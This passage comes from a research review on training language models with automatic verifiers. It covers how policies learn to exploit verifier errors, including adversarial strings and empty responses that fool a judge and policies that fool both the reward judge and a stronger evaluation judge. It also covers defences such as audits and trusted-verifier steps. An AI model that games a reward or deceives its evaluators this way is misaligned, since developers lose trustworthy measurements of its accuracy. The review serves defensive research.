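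One reason for the small gains is that GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers in the same group. If a better verifier accepts a whole group of correct answers that the old one rejected, its test accuracy rises, but the answers still earn equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. Removing random errors may also only speed up learning that would have happened anyway.

A more accurate verifier can be worse for training if its remaining errors are easier to exploit. Egashira and colleagues cite a study in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but produced worse policies, because the policies learned to exploit the verifiers' errors. A fixed test set contains few of the strange responses that a policy may discover during training.

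Some researchers therefore retrain the verifier on its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe the results of *AdvJudge-Zero*, which searched for short strings that make a language-model judge approve wrong answers. Of 10 mathematics training runs against an ordinary judge, 5 collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on these strings, false acceptances fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the collapses recurred. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time.

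Applying this to factuality would be harder. An empty response is obviously wrong, so labelling it takes no research, but someone has to investigate each invented detail about, say, a village doctor before a verifier can learn from it. Retraining on such examples could also teach the verifier to reject true claims about obscure people.

Combining verifiers multiplies the computation needed and helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Nine language-model judges can provide little more than the equivalent of two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi mention a more elaborate method that accounts for the judges' shared biases. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two strings known to trick judges, but they cite no published test of it as a training reward. For factuality, verifiers that search different sources would probably add more than several models reading the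 same page.

### What the training record can't guarantee

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that studying a training run, for example by looking for sudden changes in style, can't guarantee that a developer will find the verifier's mistakes. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks.) The training record in their proof contains every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness apart from the verdicts.

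Suppose a verifier accepts both 1951 and 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year. With the same verifier, starting model and training method, the training records would be the same whether he was born in 1955 or 1951, because the truth can affect training only through the verdicts, which are the same in both cases. A rule that uses the record to make "1951" rarer without making "1955" rarer would therefore do so even if he was born in 1951, suppressing the correct answer and leaving the error alone.

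So no such rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct responses. By similar reasoning, we can't tell from the record whether accepted errors exist or which responses contain them. The limit also applies to the KL penalty, because the penalty uses only the policy and its starting point. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Allowing false rejections would add more possibilities for which responses are correct, so the same limit should apply to factuality checkers.

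The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method can still succeed if its assumptions are true. For example, a penalty on long answers reduces errors if long answers are worse, but the developer has to learn this from something other than the record.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric for each question in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and calculated how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. Across four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifiers, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end of training.

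A developer could have used this signal to stop training at about the right time, without using three large models to grade every criterion. But a biography has no rubric to put in the prompt. Retrieved documents might replace the rubric, although a policy that copied a misleading page would then appear to be improving.

### Training on audited errors

Since the record isn't enough, Moya and colleagues add audits, which are trusted labels showing whether accepted responses are correct. Training the model to make audited errors less likely can also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same model weights. In one simulation, such training initially made both rarer.

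Their method, projected audit correction, changes the direction of each update to

$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

Here *g* is the direction that raises the verifier's reward fastest, *h* is the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets keeps only the part of *h* at right angles to *g*, so the correction has no immediate effect on how often the verifier accepts responses. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The guarantee requires a large enough λ and audits that cover all the accepted errors the policy still makes.

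Moya and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected.

| Training | Share of responses correct |
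|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses from the model trained with ordinary GRPO, even though the model had failed almost completely. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing them all. This was probably because the model could earn the reward wrongly by copying the hint, which a few audits are enough to expose. False claims in biographies have much less in common, so labelling one invented date may do little to discourage others.

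Factuality checkers also reject true claims, which weakens the guarantee. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy stops producing correct responses that the verifier rejects, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

Auditing may be affordable for a small training run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their factuality model on roughly 16,000 responses. Auditing a quarter of them at about $4 each would cost $16,000. That price is based on short biographies, so long answers would cost more.

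Targeted audits may save money. In research on training without answer keys, Gupta and Joshi report that buying labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when they targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. They also describe an audit of software tests that used 16 sample programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false acceptances. A developer who caches web pages for each prompt could similarly look for misleading pages before training.

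### Occasional steps with a trusted verifier

Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some training steps and a less reliable one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic task, where a program could supply correct verdicts. Using the program for one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stalled early, and the models still learned, but later than usual.

The same schedule only delayed collapse in the runs that had collapsed. Preventing it took a trusted verdict on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the feature that fooled the weaker verifier, adding it to otherwise correct solutions. The weaker verifier then accepted everything, so its steps provided no signal and the models learned almost entirely from the trusted steps.

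For the 16,000-response factuality run, human verdicts on one step in ten would cover 1,600 responses and cost about $6,400. Checking every second step would cost about $32,000, and training would have to pause while people checked the answers. A stronger automatic verifier would be faster, but the policy could learn to exploit any mistakes that both it and the cheap verifier make. The cheap verifier would also pass the resulting errors if a developer later used it to monitor the finished model.

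### Checking that a factuality gain is real

The evidence for these remedies comes from mathematics, code, rubric grading and small artificial tasks. Factuality studies have tested KL penalties, relevance terms and scorers that stay frozen during training, but none of the factuality studies described earlier tested the noise corrections, verifier hardening, audit correction or periodic trusted verdicts. Gupta and Joshi's review, which covers work up to September 2026, cites no test of these four methods with a factuality reward. They found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models.

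A developer can check whether a measured gain in factual precision is real by measuring how often the checker rejects true claims and accepts false ones in the model's own answers, at the start and end of training. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and the checker accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Measured factual precision is then 62%. If training makes the false claims more convincing, so that the checker accepts 60% of them, the measured figure rises to 78% even though the model is no more accurate.

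Other checks guard against different problems:

| Check | What it could reveal | Factuality studies that did it |
|---|---|---|
| A different checker for evaluation | Gains specific to the training checker | Partly: Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed the models but kept VeriScore's method |
| Human checks of the trained model's answers | Errors that automatic checkers share | Prasad and colleagues checked labels and grades by hand but gave no error rate |
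| Number of correct claims | Precision gained by leaving out facts | Tian and colleagues; Chen, Kulikov and colleagues; Chen, Asai and colleagues |
| Relevance or overall quality | Padding and drift from the question | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues; Chen, Asai and colleagues; Li, Wang and colleagues |
| Abstention rate | Excessive refusal or guessing | Chen, Asai and colleagues; Wei and colleagues |
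| Both error rates, before and after training | A checker that gets worse on the model's answers | No example among the results described earlier |

A different automatic checker isn't enough by itself to detect verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to fool both the judge that supplied the reward and the separate, stronger judge meant to evaluate them. One such policy won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing test. Relevance scores have the same weakness, since they usually come from a language model too.

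Gupta and Joshi also propose a standard set of details for studies to report, including the verifier's version and settings, the separate grader used for evaluation, the share of verdicts that were unusable, and results from deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. They ask for repeated runs, more than one family of models, and scores from both the best and the final checkpoint. They also recommend a comparison run with random rewards. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so a gain alone doesn't show that the model learned anything from the verifier.

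Human checks cost the most, but a fairly small sample can be useful. If the verifier accepts a quarter of false claims, checking 200 false claims would measure that rate to within about six percentage points. If one claim in ten is false, people would have to check about 2,000 claims to find 200 false ones. That is about 50 answers as long as those from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' main model. The sample would need more answers if errors cluster within them. At $4 an answer, 50 answers would cost $200. Even at $40 an answer, checking the model before and after a training run like theirs, which used 72 GPUs, would cost $4,000.
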